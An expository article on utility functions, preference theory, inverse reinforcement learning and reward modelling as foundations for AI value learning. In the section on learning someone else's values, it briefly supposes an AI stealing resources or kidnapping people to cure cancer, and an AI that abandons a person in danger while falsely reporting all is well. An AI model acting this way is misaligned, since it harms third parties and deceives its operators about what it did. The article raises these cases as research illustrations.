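# Utility functions as representations of preferences over outcomes in AI value learning

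## Preferences, outcomes and utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers developed the idea to describe how people choose, especially when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on a person's behalf needs some representation of what that person cares about, and researchers usually propose a utility function because a machine can compare numbers and look for the action that scores highest. Value learning aims to have the AI form this representation from evidence about the person, so that programmers don't have to write it by hand.

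Researchers disagree about whether people have utility functions and whether an AI could discover them. The debate is hard to follow without a few definitions and a theorem from the 1940s.

### Outcomes and preferences

An outcome is a way things could turn out. It can be as small as getting tea instead of coffee or as large as a country being at peace. Philosophers often define an outcome more precisely as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete specification of how everything might be. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, which is the set of all worlds in which the tower stands in Rome, whatever else differs between them.

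A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. In standard notation, the weak preference A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. A utility function u represents the agent's preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

In decision theory, "utility" covers whatever motivates the agent. The word is easy to misread because most writers until the early twentieth century used it to mean a quantity of pleasure, and many still use it to mean welfare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, gives the example of a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for the sake of her children. Her utility for that outcome is high because she wants it, even if it makes her own life worse.

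Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8. A function that represents only the order of her preferences is an ordinal utility function, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the person can compare every pair and her comparisons never form a cycle. The economist Vilfredo Pareto and his followers thought that nobody could learn more than this order from people's choices. In the 1930s, according to the Encyclopedia, economists went further and argued for dropping all richer notions of utility, which they associated with the old psychology of pleasure.

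A ranking of outcomes is not enough for an agent that has to act under uncertainty, as an AI nearly always does. *Values*, an introduction to the theory of agents, describes a choice between going left, which leaves the world as it is, and going right, which may lead to something good or something bad. The agent can't decide just by knowing that good beats neutral and neutral beats bad. Whether the chance of the good outcome is worth the risk of the bad one depends on how much better or worse each is than the status quo.

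### Measuring utility with gambles

The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure those distances in 1926. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a simpler version, which uses gambles. For example, we could offer the woman with the three drinks a choice between coffee and a coin toss that gives her either tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, this one additional preference shows that she values coffee closer to tea than to milk.

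With all probabilities available, and not only the coin's, the same question yields a number. Say that Ana is waiting to hear about a job. The best outcome for her is to get the new post, the worst is to end up unemployed, and between them lies keeping the job she has. Set u(new post) = 1 and u(unemployed) = 0. Now ask her to choose between keeping her present job for certain and a gamble that gives her the new post with probability p and unemployment otherwise. At p = 50% she keeps her job. At p = 90% she takes the gamble. Somewhere between, she can't choose, and suppose that point is 70%. The expected utility of the gamble, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is

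0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Since Ana considers her present job exactly as good as this gamble, u(present job) = 0.7.

The number means that the difference in utility between unemployment and Ana's present job is 70% of the difference between unemployment and the new post. It does not mean that she is 70% satisfied with her job.

The method also assigns utilities to outcomes better or worse than both endpoints. If Ana is indifferent between the new post and a coin toss between a dream job and unemployment, then 1 = 0.5 × u(dream job), and the dream job has utility 2. If she is also indifferent between certain unemployment and a gamble with an 80% chance of the new post and a 20% chance of a long illness, then 0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(illness), and the illness has utility −4.

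The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 100 and adding 20 puts unemployment at 20, the present job at 90 and the new post at 120. A coin toss between the new post and unemployment, which had an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.7 for the present job, now has 70 against 90, so the present job is still preferred. More generally, if u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero, the expected utility of every gamble changes from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the ranking of gambles stays the same.

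Other changes can alter which gambles a utility function favors, even when they keep the order of the outcomes. Squaring Ana's original numbers, for example, gives 0, 0.49 and 1. The coin toss, at 0.5, now beats her present job, at 0.49, so an AI that used the squared function would gamble with her livelihood against her wishes. A utility function is called cardinal if positive rescaling and shifting are the only changes that preserve the preferences it represents, including those over gambles. An AI needs this kind of function to weigh risks for someone.

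Utility scales are usually compared to temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and calling the second temperature twice the first is meaningless. The conversion does preserve ratios of differences. Similarly, saying that the dream job has "twice" the utility of the new post is meaningless, but saying that unemployment is as far below the new post as the dream job is above it is meaningful. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, nobody can compare Ana's utilities with another person's without further assumptions. Two people can agree on every choice between gambles even if one loves the best outcome and the other finds it barely tolerable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on this limit, which becomes important once an AI serves more than one person.

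### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The calculation for Ana rested on an assumption, namely that she judges a gamble by the average utility of its prizes. Why should she? The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved replaces that assumption with conditions on preferences alone. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern printed the proof only in the second edition of their book, as an appendix.) Write pA + (1−p)B for a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B can be outcomes or gambles themselves. In modern form, the four axioms are these:

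- Completeness. The person can compare any two options: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity. The comparisons line up: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity. Some mixture of a better and a worse option matches anything in between: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- Independence. Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change it: for every C and every p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

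A person's preferences over gambles satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble that yields each outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …. The function u is unique except that it can be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

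Ana's case shows roughly why this works. By Continuity, there is a chance of the new post, in her case 70%, at which she finds the gamble and her present job equally good. Suppose a coin toss leaves her with her present job on heads and unemployed on tails. By Independence, she can replace the present job with its matching gamble without making the toss better or worse. Heads now gives her a 70% chance of the new post, so her overall chance is 35%, and otherwise she is unemployed. Averaging the utilities gives the same figure, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Any gamble can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and Ana prefers whichever gamble gives the larger chance.

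Multiplying 50% by 70% in that argument assumes that Ana cares only about the overall chances, not about the number of stages in the gamble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, Reduction, while other presentations build it into the definition of a gamble. People who enjoy the thrill of a bet or can't bear the suspense may violate it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that their axioms left no room for a special utility of gambling. They wrote that they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate."

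Critics have objected to each of the axioms, and real people violate several of them. Some objections are weaker than they first appear. For example, many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, which would violate Continuity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Completeness is harder to defend, and von Neumann and Morgenstern were themselves unsure of it. They thought it might be more realistic to allow that a person can neither rank two options nor call them equally good, and they noted that without the axiom, a theory would need several numbers at once to describe utility.

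The theorem describes the pattern of a person's preferences but doesn't explain how she arrives at them. Ana can satisfy the axioms without computing anything or having a number in her head. Satisfying them makes her preferences consistent, but not necessarily wise. For value learning, the theorem implies that if a person's preferences fit the axioms, a single function captures them, and enough truthful answers about gambles would determine that function as precisely as anyone could need.

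### Reward, return and value

AI researchers have their own vocabulary for this subject, which overlaps confusingly with that of economists. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical signal. A reward function assigns a number to individual states or actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a course of events, often discounted so that later rewards count for less.

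A delivery robot that gets −1 for each of two steps along a corridor and then 10 for handing over the parcel has a return of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

In reinforcement learning, the "value function" is the return that an agent can expect from a given state onwards, given how it behaves. If the robot drops the parcel half the time and then gets a return of −2 instead of 8, the undiscounted value of its starting position is 3. A more careful robot would have a higher value function with the same reward function, so this value function depends on both what is good and how competent the agent is. In what follows, a person's value function V(o) is instead the function from outcomes to how good or bad the person takes them to be.

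Utility and return are more closely related. A return scores a whole course of events, as a utility function can, but it must do so by adding up scores for the parts. How restrictive this is depends on what the reward can take into account. *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that it makes little difference whether an AI maximises a utility function or a reward function if either can depend on the entire history, but rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on the current state. Many papers on value learning still use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. De Font-Reaulx objects to this. He identifies V with a cardinal utility function and reserves "reward" for a more basic evaluation of experience, which a person combines with beliefs about what leads to what to work out how good an outcome is overall.

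### Learning someone else's values

Daniel Dewey gave an early statement of value learning in 2011. He argued that a reinforcement learning agent aims to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from it. As an alternative, he defined value learners, which are agents that maximise a utility function they do not know at the outset and have to learn. Their designers need not supply the function, but they must specify what counts as evidence about it, and much of the later controversy concerns that specification.

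Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asked how one could construct a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. A very capable system whose only goal was to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, since nothing in the goal rules it out. Even if the system understood what its operators meant, it might have no motive to comply. Writing down everything that matters by hand seemed hopeless to Soares, as does writing down what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Programmers instead train a system to recognize cats from labelled pictures, and a system could similarly learn values from labelled outcomes. But Soares left open the question of what a data set of outcomes would look like.

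He insisted that the labels should attach to outcomes and not to what someone observes. For example, suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can bring the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the saved resources on making the operator's life more pleasant. An operator who trusts the report sees the same good news in both cases, plus some extra comforts in the second. Labels based on observations would therefore favor the betrayal, though hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer it.

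De Font-Reaulx formalises the task by representing a person's values as a function V, which pairs each outcome o with a number v for how good or bad the person would judge it to be on encountering it. V therefore covers outcomes the person has never thought about. The AI cannot observe V directly, so it forms an estimate V′ from evidence, mostly the person's behaviour, and acts to maximise V′. Where V′ differs from V, the AI pursues something the person does not want, and the error does more harm the more capable the AI is. V′ can also match V on everything the person has ever spoken about or acted on and still be wrong elsewhere.

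Researchers differ in how much of V they want to learn. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) approached the problem from reinforcement learning and proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training an agent on it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* aimed for an agent that behaves as its user intends, which for a limited task may require only a small part of V. Ambitious value learning, as described in *What is ambitious value learning?*, tries to learn all of V from people's behaviour, as an explicit utility function that captures what they care about. Its appeal is that the AI could then do better than the people it learned from, whereas a system that only imitates a person can at best match that person, mistakes included.

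### Valuing an outcome and acting on it

Most of the evidence about V comes from people's actions, which don't always reflect what they value. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. The action is the same in both cases, but an AI that restocks his kitchen would benefit from knowing which is true. If the AI already has reason to think that Ben hates anchovies, it is more likely that he took the can by mistake.

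People also have preferences about many outcomes they cannot affect. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. This is a preference between outcomes like any other, even though he will never get to choose between them.

Researchers disagree about what a utility function for Ben would describe. On one view, which economists call revealed preference, it summarises his choices, and there is no further fact about him that it should capture. Others think it describes what Ben values, a psychological fact that explains his choices but that they can misrepresent, as they may have done at the supermarket shelf. Others doubt that Ben has a complete ranking of outcomes, and hold that someone must build the function from his partial preferences, the scattered and sometimes conflicting judgements that he does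 make. Some think that no single utility function can represent a person's values, however carefully one builds it.

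## The view that a utility function summarises choices

Many economists hold the revealed preference view, according to which the utility of 0.7 for Ana's present job marks only the point at which her choices between gambles switch. Dietrich and List (2012) call this view behaviourism and argue against it in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena that underlie behaviour.

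Recent defenders of behaviourism about preference claim that the mathematics requires only a summary of choices, and that for many purposes nobody needs more. This is more modest than the claim that people have no inner life, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Reading preferences off purchases

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying shoppers using only prices and purchases, with no assumptions about pleasure. His test of consistency is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should not buy B when she could have afforded A.

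Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a woman spends £9 on one apple and four loaves. Four apples and one loaf would have cost her £6, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £9 on four apples and one loaf, although the basket with more bread would have cost only £6. If she has some use for the £3 she could have saved, no utility function can account for both purchases, because it would have to assign each basket a higher number than the other.

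*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how economists developed this test. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases, so that a shopper also fails if she reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits a utility function exactly when it passes a version of the test that allows for ties. An observer can therefore tell from receipts alone whether a utility function would describe the shopper and, if so, construct one.

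The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer revived the idea in a much-debated 2008 paper. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they defined preferring x to y to mean that one would choose x over y if given the opportunity. The word "would" extends the definition beyond past purchases to hypothetical choices. It covers a man's preference that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, as long as there is a fact about what he would choose if he could control the weather. Critics doubt that such hypothetical choices can serve every purpose for which economists need preferences.

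### Savage's derivation of beliefs and utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have given probabilities. Most real decisions don't, so a choice depends on what the person believes as well as on what she wants. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive both from preferences.

Savage described each option as an act, which assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. Taking an umbrella, for instance, means carrying it and staying dry if it rains, and carrying it unnecessarily if it doesn't. The decision-maker ranks acts, and her beliefs can be inferred from how she ranks bets. If Ana can choose between £100 if the firm calls her by Friday and £100 if it does not, and she takes the first bet, she considers the call more likely than not, since the prize is the same either way.

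Further bets turn this into a number. Three tosses of a coin can come out in eight sequences. If Ana doesn't care which of the eight she bets on, she considers them equally likely. Suppose she would rather bet on the firm's call than on any five of the sequences, but would rather bet on any six than on the call. Then her probability for the call is between 5/8 and 6/8, and longer runs of tosses can make the range as narrow as we like.

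Savage proved that if a person's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability assignment over events and a utility function over outcomes such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, resembles Independence. It requires that states in which two acts lead to the same outcome make no difference to which act she prefers.

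The derivation also requires that an outcome be worth the same in every state. A man may prefer winning an umbrella if it rains to winning one if it stays dry, even though he thinks rain is unlikely, because he has no use for an umbrella in the sun. Under Savage's method, his choice would wrongly imply that he thinks rain is likely. The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, as "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in the sun", but the theory then requires preferences about combinations that could never occur, such as getting "an umbrella in the rain" on a dry day.

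Savage's theorem is a powerful result for behaviourists because it suggests that probabilities, as well as utilities, can summarise a pattern of choices, so an observer who saw enough of a person's choices would not need separate access to their beliefs. In practice nobody faces so many bets, and machine learning researchers mostly assume the beliefs instead of deriving them from choices.

### Why stop at choice?

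The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural reading of utility in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). Most philosophers of decision theory think that decision theory refines everyday explanations of behaviour, in which people act on beliefs and desires, and that utilities must therefore be mental states. Thoma accepts that such explanations are worth having but denies that interpreting utilities as mental states provides them.

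She starts from the fact that people choose in many ways. They deliberate, follow habits and give in to impulses, and psychologists disagree about many of the mechanisms involved. Researchers have even applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory that requires only consistent choices can cover all of these cases before psychologists settle their disputes.

Thoma's main argument concerns the level of detail at which choices become consistent. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate has a good explanation for this. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. A decision-theoretic model whose only outcomes are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea" can't represent these choices. She isn't indifferent, because on each day she would have gone to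 some trouble to get the drink she chose. So in this model she would have to prefer coffee to tea and tea to coffee.

The modeller can restore consistency by assigning utilities to more detailed outcomes, such as coffee on a day without a meeting, when she is not running late and there is enough left for the flatmate. But someone who makes coffee half asleep might think only of coffee, and never have formed an attitude to that full combination. Her choices over the months may still be consistent at that level of detail, and a utility function may predict them well. If utilities had to be mental states, the theory would not apply to her, or to much of the everyday shopping that economists study.

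Mentalists reply that without mental states the theory can't explain anything. Thoma questions what a detailed preference would add to an explanation. Suppose a child swaps one mythical-creature card for another, and we ask why. "Because I preferred it" would tell us little, even if it reported a real mental state. We want to know whether the new card is prettier, completes a set or wins games. Those broader likings do explain the swap, and an observer can infer them from a pattern of swaps just as well as from a pattern of detailed preferences. Thoma adds that the two patterns differ only when the child acts against her preferences, in which case the preferences don't explain what she did.

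In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) responds to the related complaint that explaining a choice by a preference is circular if preferences are choices. She holds that the explanation works by unification, that is, by showing how one choice fits with many others. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 with the example of a map of England. A cartographer draws the map only from the terrain, but it still helps to explain the terrain.

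Thoma's one concession, in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), is that the observer must describe the options as the person sees them. This matters for value learning because a behaviourist must then know something about the person's beliefs before treating their behaviour as evidence. If Ben mistook the anchovies for tuna, recording his choice as "anchovies" gets his preferences wrong. Thoma regards the concession as a limited form of mentalism, since the preference itself is still only a choice between options described in this way.

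Her defence is stronger against the idea that a utility function directly measures something in the mind than as a reason to stop investigating once one has the function. Moscati agrees with her about the benefits of treating psychology as a black box but points out that she doesn't weigh them against the benefits of opening it. Her own argument also gives the broader likings an important role, and an AI could better help the coffee drinker on an unusual morning if it knew about her nerves.

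### Telling people what to do

The case so far concerns describing and predicting choices. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, disagrees with Thoma and thinks mentalism is the better reading for that purpose. But he thinks decision theory needs the behavioural reading when the aim is to say how people should choose.

There is a good reason to agree with him about advice. Suppose a brain scanner measures how strongly Ana desires each outcome, and it gives her present job 0.7 on a scale where unemployment is 0 and the new post is 1. She should be indifferent between keeping her job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the new post and a 30% chance of unemployment only if she ought to judge gambles by their average desire. She might reasonably care about the worst case as well. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't settle this, because it doesn't guarantee that the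 utility function it yields matches the scanner's measurements.

The behavioural reading leaves no such gap. Utilities are by definition the numbers whose average matches Ana's preferences, so telling her to maximise expected utility is telling her to keep her preferences consistent in the way the axioms require. Any reason she has to follow that instruction therefore comes from the axioms.

Treating a utility function as a summary of choices makes decision theory easier to defend, but it also limits the advice the theory can give. According to an argument discussed in José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a theory that requires only consistency can't restrict what someone does in a new situation. If Ana has never chosen between a job abroad and a job at home, she can choose either one and adjust the rest of her preferences to fit. Similarly, an AI that had only her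 past choices couldn't infer which job she would prefer unless it made assumptions about how those choices extend to new situations.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Machine learning researchers came to the problem from robotics. A reinforcement learning program can learn to win at chess because a win is easy to score, but nobody knows how to write down a reward function for scrambling an egg. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring the reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well, a method called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a method that economists had developed earlier, and the two are nearly identical.

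IRL begins with a record of situations and actions. Suppose Clara cycles to work either through a park or along a main road, and she takes the park on 73 of 100 mornings. The researcher next needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how her values produce her actions. The simplest one is that she always takes the better route. Under that model, even one ride along the main road rules out a strict preference for the park, unless something about the situation has changed. Early IRL methods looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour scored clearly higher than every alternative. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real behaviour is noisy and that people care about things the researcher has left out.

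Most researchers therefore assume that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. The standard version, Boltzmann rationality, takes its name from a formula in physics:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c)).

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, U(c) is its utility, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options gives the probabilities.

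With two options the total cancels when one takes the ratio of their probabilities. For Clara,

P(park) / P(road) = exp(β[U(park) − U(road)]) = 73/27 ≈ 2.7.

The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so βΔU ≈ 1, where ΔU is the difference in utility between the routes. If βΔU were 2, she would take the park on 88% of mornings, and if it were 3, on 95%. The split determines only the product of β and ΔU, so a careless chooser with a strong preference can produce the same record as a careful chooser with a weak one.

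The algorithm then scores candidate functions by how well they predict what the person did. Suppose β = 1, each minute of riding lowers Clara's utility by 0.2 units, and the park route takes five minutes longer. If one candidate function counts only time, the park route is worse by 1 unit and she would take it on 27% of mornings. If another also adds 2 units for greenery, the park route is better by 1 unit and she would take it on 73% of mornings.

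In her first ten mornings, Clara took the park seven times. The probability of that exact record is 0.27⁷ × 0.73³, or about 0.00004, if only time matters, and 0.73⁷ × 0.27³, or about 0.0022, if greenery adds 2 units. The second hypothesis makes her behaviour about 55 times as probable. A much larger bonus would fit her record worse. If greenery added 10 units, she would take the main road about one morning in 8,000, so three such rides in ten mornings would be nearly impossible.

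The algorithm searches over all possible bonuses and finds that 1.85 units gives a predicted share of park rides of 70%, the same as in those ten mornings. At that value, the greenery is worth about nine minutes of riding to Clara. The utility lost per minute of riding had to be assumed, because both routes always took the same time. With a record that included mornings with roadworks, the algorithm might be able to estimate that figure too.

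Most behaviour involves a series of choices, and an action matters partly for what it leads to. A cyclist who turns left may dislike the next street but want the canal path at the end of it. IRL algorithms handle this by scoring an action a in a situation s with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation),

where r is the candidate reward function and γ is the discount factor. The Boltzmann formula then applies to Q instead of U. For each candidate, the algorithm has to work out how someone with that reward function would plan ahead before it can compare the prediction with the record, which is why IRL needs so much computing power.

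Ziebart's version of the method simulates a cyclist who has the current candidate reward function and measures how much greenery, traffic and climbing she encounters. If the real cyclist passes more greenery than the simulated one, the algorithm raises the reward for greenery, and it stops when the totals match. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample.

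The largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. By their account, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better on the researchers' measure of global route quality. This is good evidence that a function can usefully summarise choices on a vast scale without a theory of what goes on in a traveller's head. Choosing a route is a favourable case, though, because people do it often and the map lists most of the options.

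An algorithm that learns a reward function from behaviour can adapt to changed circumstances better than one that copies the behaviour directly. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained simulated four-legged robots and then disabled two of the legs. A robot trained by imitation failed completely. When the researchers instead extracted a reward function from the demonstrations and let the robot learn from it, the robot developed a new way of crawling, because the goal still applied after the old movements had stopped working.

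### The same model in economics

Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice. Daniel McFadden worked out the mathematics for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987 with a study of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. Replacing an engine early wastes money, and replacing it late risks a breakdown, so the manager's decisions reveal how he weighed that waste against that risk.

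Economists explain the noise in behaviour differently from most IRL researchers. In their models, the person always takes the option that is best for her at that moment. Her utility has a part that the observer can model and a random part, or shock, that only she can see. Clara takes the main road on 27 mornings because it has rained and the park is muddy, or because she needs to post a letter. She chooses the park whenever

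U(park) + shock(park) > U(road) + shock(road).

If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference between two of them follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The probability that Clara takes the park is then 1/(1 + exp(−ΔU)), which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. The more the shocks vary, the smaller β is.

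Ziebart's approach reaches the formula by another route. It assumes that the person values variety in her own behaviour, as if she received a bonus for keeping her choices spread out. Write q(c) for the probability with which she chooses option c. She picks these probabilities to maximise

Σ q(c)U(c) − (1/β) Σ q(c) log q(c),

where the second term, called entropy, is largest when all options are equally likely. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, gives log q(c) = βU(c) + constant, which is again the Boltzmann formula.

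Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models remain equivalent for sequences of choices when their scales match. They then imply the same action probabilities, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them. Other researchers use the formula to represent mistakes. An AI planning Clara's route would have to decide between these interpretations. If her 27 rides along the main road were mistakes, it should send her through the park every day, but if she had good reasons that the record doesn't show, it should let her choose each morning.

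Economists want utility functions mainly to predict what people will do under policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data can't show directly what a cut would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated the car market under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make most citizens better off, increase total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

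The study shows what a utility function adds to a list of past choices, but its forecast was about a reform that had not taken place, so the forecast is not evidence that the method works. Field experiments provide better evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model only to people who had not received a treatment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave.

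The Danish study also goes beyond prediction when it concludes that citizens would be better off. A strict behaviourist can say that citizens would choose the new arrangement over the old one, but the claim that it would be good for them requires a further premise, that people benefit from getting what they would choose.

### Comparisons as choices

The Boltzmann formula has spread most widely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training language models. Lambert (2026) describes the basic process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between its responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The approach suits goals that people can recognize but find hard to put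 into words.

A reward model is a program that assigns a number r to each response. To fit it, developers usually assume that a person shown responses A and B will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. It is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the scores as utilities and β set to 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, the same rate at which Clara chooses the park.

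Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the person prefers the response that scored one point higher, and 1.31 if she prefers the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other or reverses their order.

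The formula also imposes a condition that Samuelson and Afriat did not. If people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, then A must score two points above C, and people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Rawat notes that this condition is strictly stronger than the consistency economists require of purchases, because it constrains how often people choose each option as well as how they rank them.

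Rawat distinguishes RLHF from IRL because RLHF aims to obtain a reward for training, not to explain someone's behaviour. But the statistical assumption is the same. A developer who uses the formula treats a person's statement that A is better as if she had chosen A for herself, with the same kind of noise. An advantage is that people can compare outcomes that nobody has to bring about. However, someone who compares two answers to a stranger's medical question is unaffected by either, whereas Clara has to ride the route she picks.

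### What the method assumes about the person

Each step of IRL relies on assumptions about the person. When we pool many of her choices, we assume that her preferences stayed the same, or changed only in ways that the description of the situation captures. If Clara grew tired of the park in June, a single function fitted to the whole year would describe a mild liking that she never had. Thoma's coffee and tea example shows how hard it can be to tell a change of preference from a detail that the observer left out.

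Predicting a person's actions from their utility function requires an assumption about their beliefs. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the actual probabilities. Some newer inverse reinforcement learning methods learn directly from recorded sequences of events without estimating those probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly rely on the same assumption.

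Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied serves in professional tennis. They assumed that a server wants to win the game and used the direction of serves to infer what players believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the players served suboptimally. If they had instead assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward, they might have mistakenly concluded that the players liked serving to one side.

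The Boltzmann formula also needs a list of the options the person considered, because it divides by a sum over those options. Suppose Clara would love a canal path but has never heard of it. If the algorithm includes the path among her options, it will treat her failure to use the path as strong evidence that she dislikes it.

The formula's predictions also depend on how the researcher divides up the options. If someone takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half, the formula implies that she values them equally. If the company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour, the formula predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time, so her share of trips by train falls from a half to a third. A real traveller would probably keep taking the train half the time and divide her bus trips between the two colours. The formula goes wrong because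 it assumes that whatever disturbs her choice affects each option independently, whereas a reason to avoid one bus is usually a reason to avoid the other.

Finally, scoring functions by their predictions assumes that departures from the best choice are random. Occasional slips in both directions do little harm because the formula allows for them, but a steady bias does more. If Clara turns into the park out of habit on mornings when she would rather be early for work, the algorithm will treat those rides as evidence that she prefers the park. Rawat and Rust observe that people can't be perfect optimisers, since a chess program can beat all of them. They add that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who fall short, or on telling whether they do so because they can't find the best action or because they have false beliefs.

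## The view that a utility function describes what a person values

Clara's habit of riding through the park can mislead an algorithm only if there is a fact about which route she would rather have taken. Mentalists think there is, because they hold that how good or bad a person considers an outcome is part of her psychology, and that her behaviour is often incomplete and sometimes misleading evidence of it.

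*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two. The child knows that pointing at a tray means getting the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and end up with two. A utility function fitted to these choices would assign two treats a higher utility than five. It might predict the next attempt quite well, but hardly anyone would conclude that the children want fewer treats.

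People also have values that have never affected their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He takes values to be psychological facts, and says readers may substitute "desire" or "preference" if they prefer. His value function V covers the scorpion because it represents how he would judge an outcome if he encountered it.

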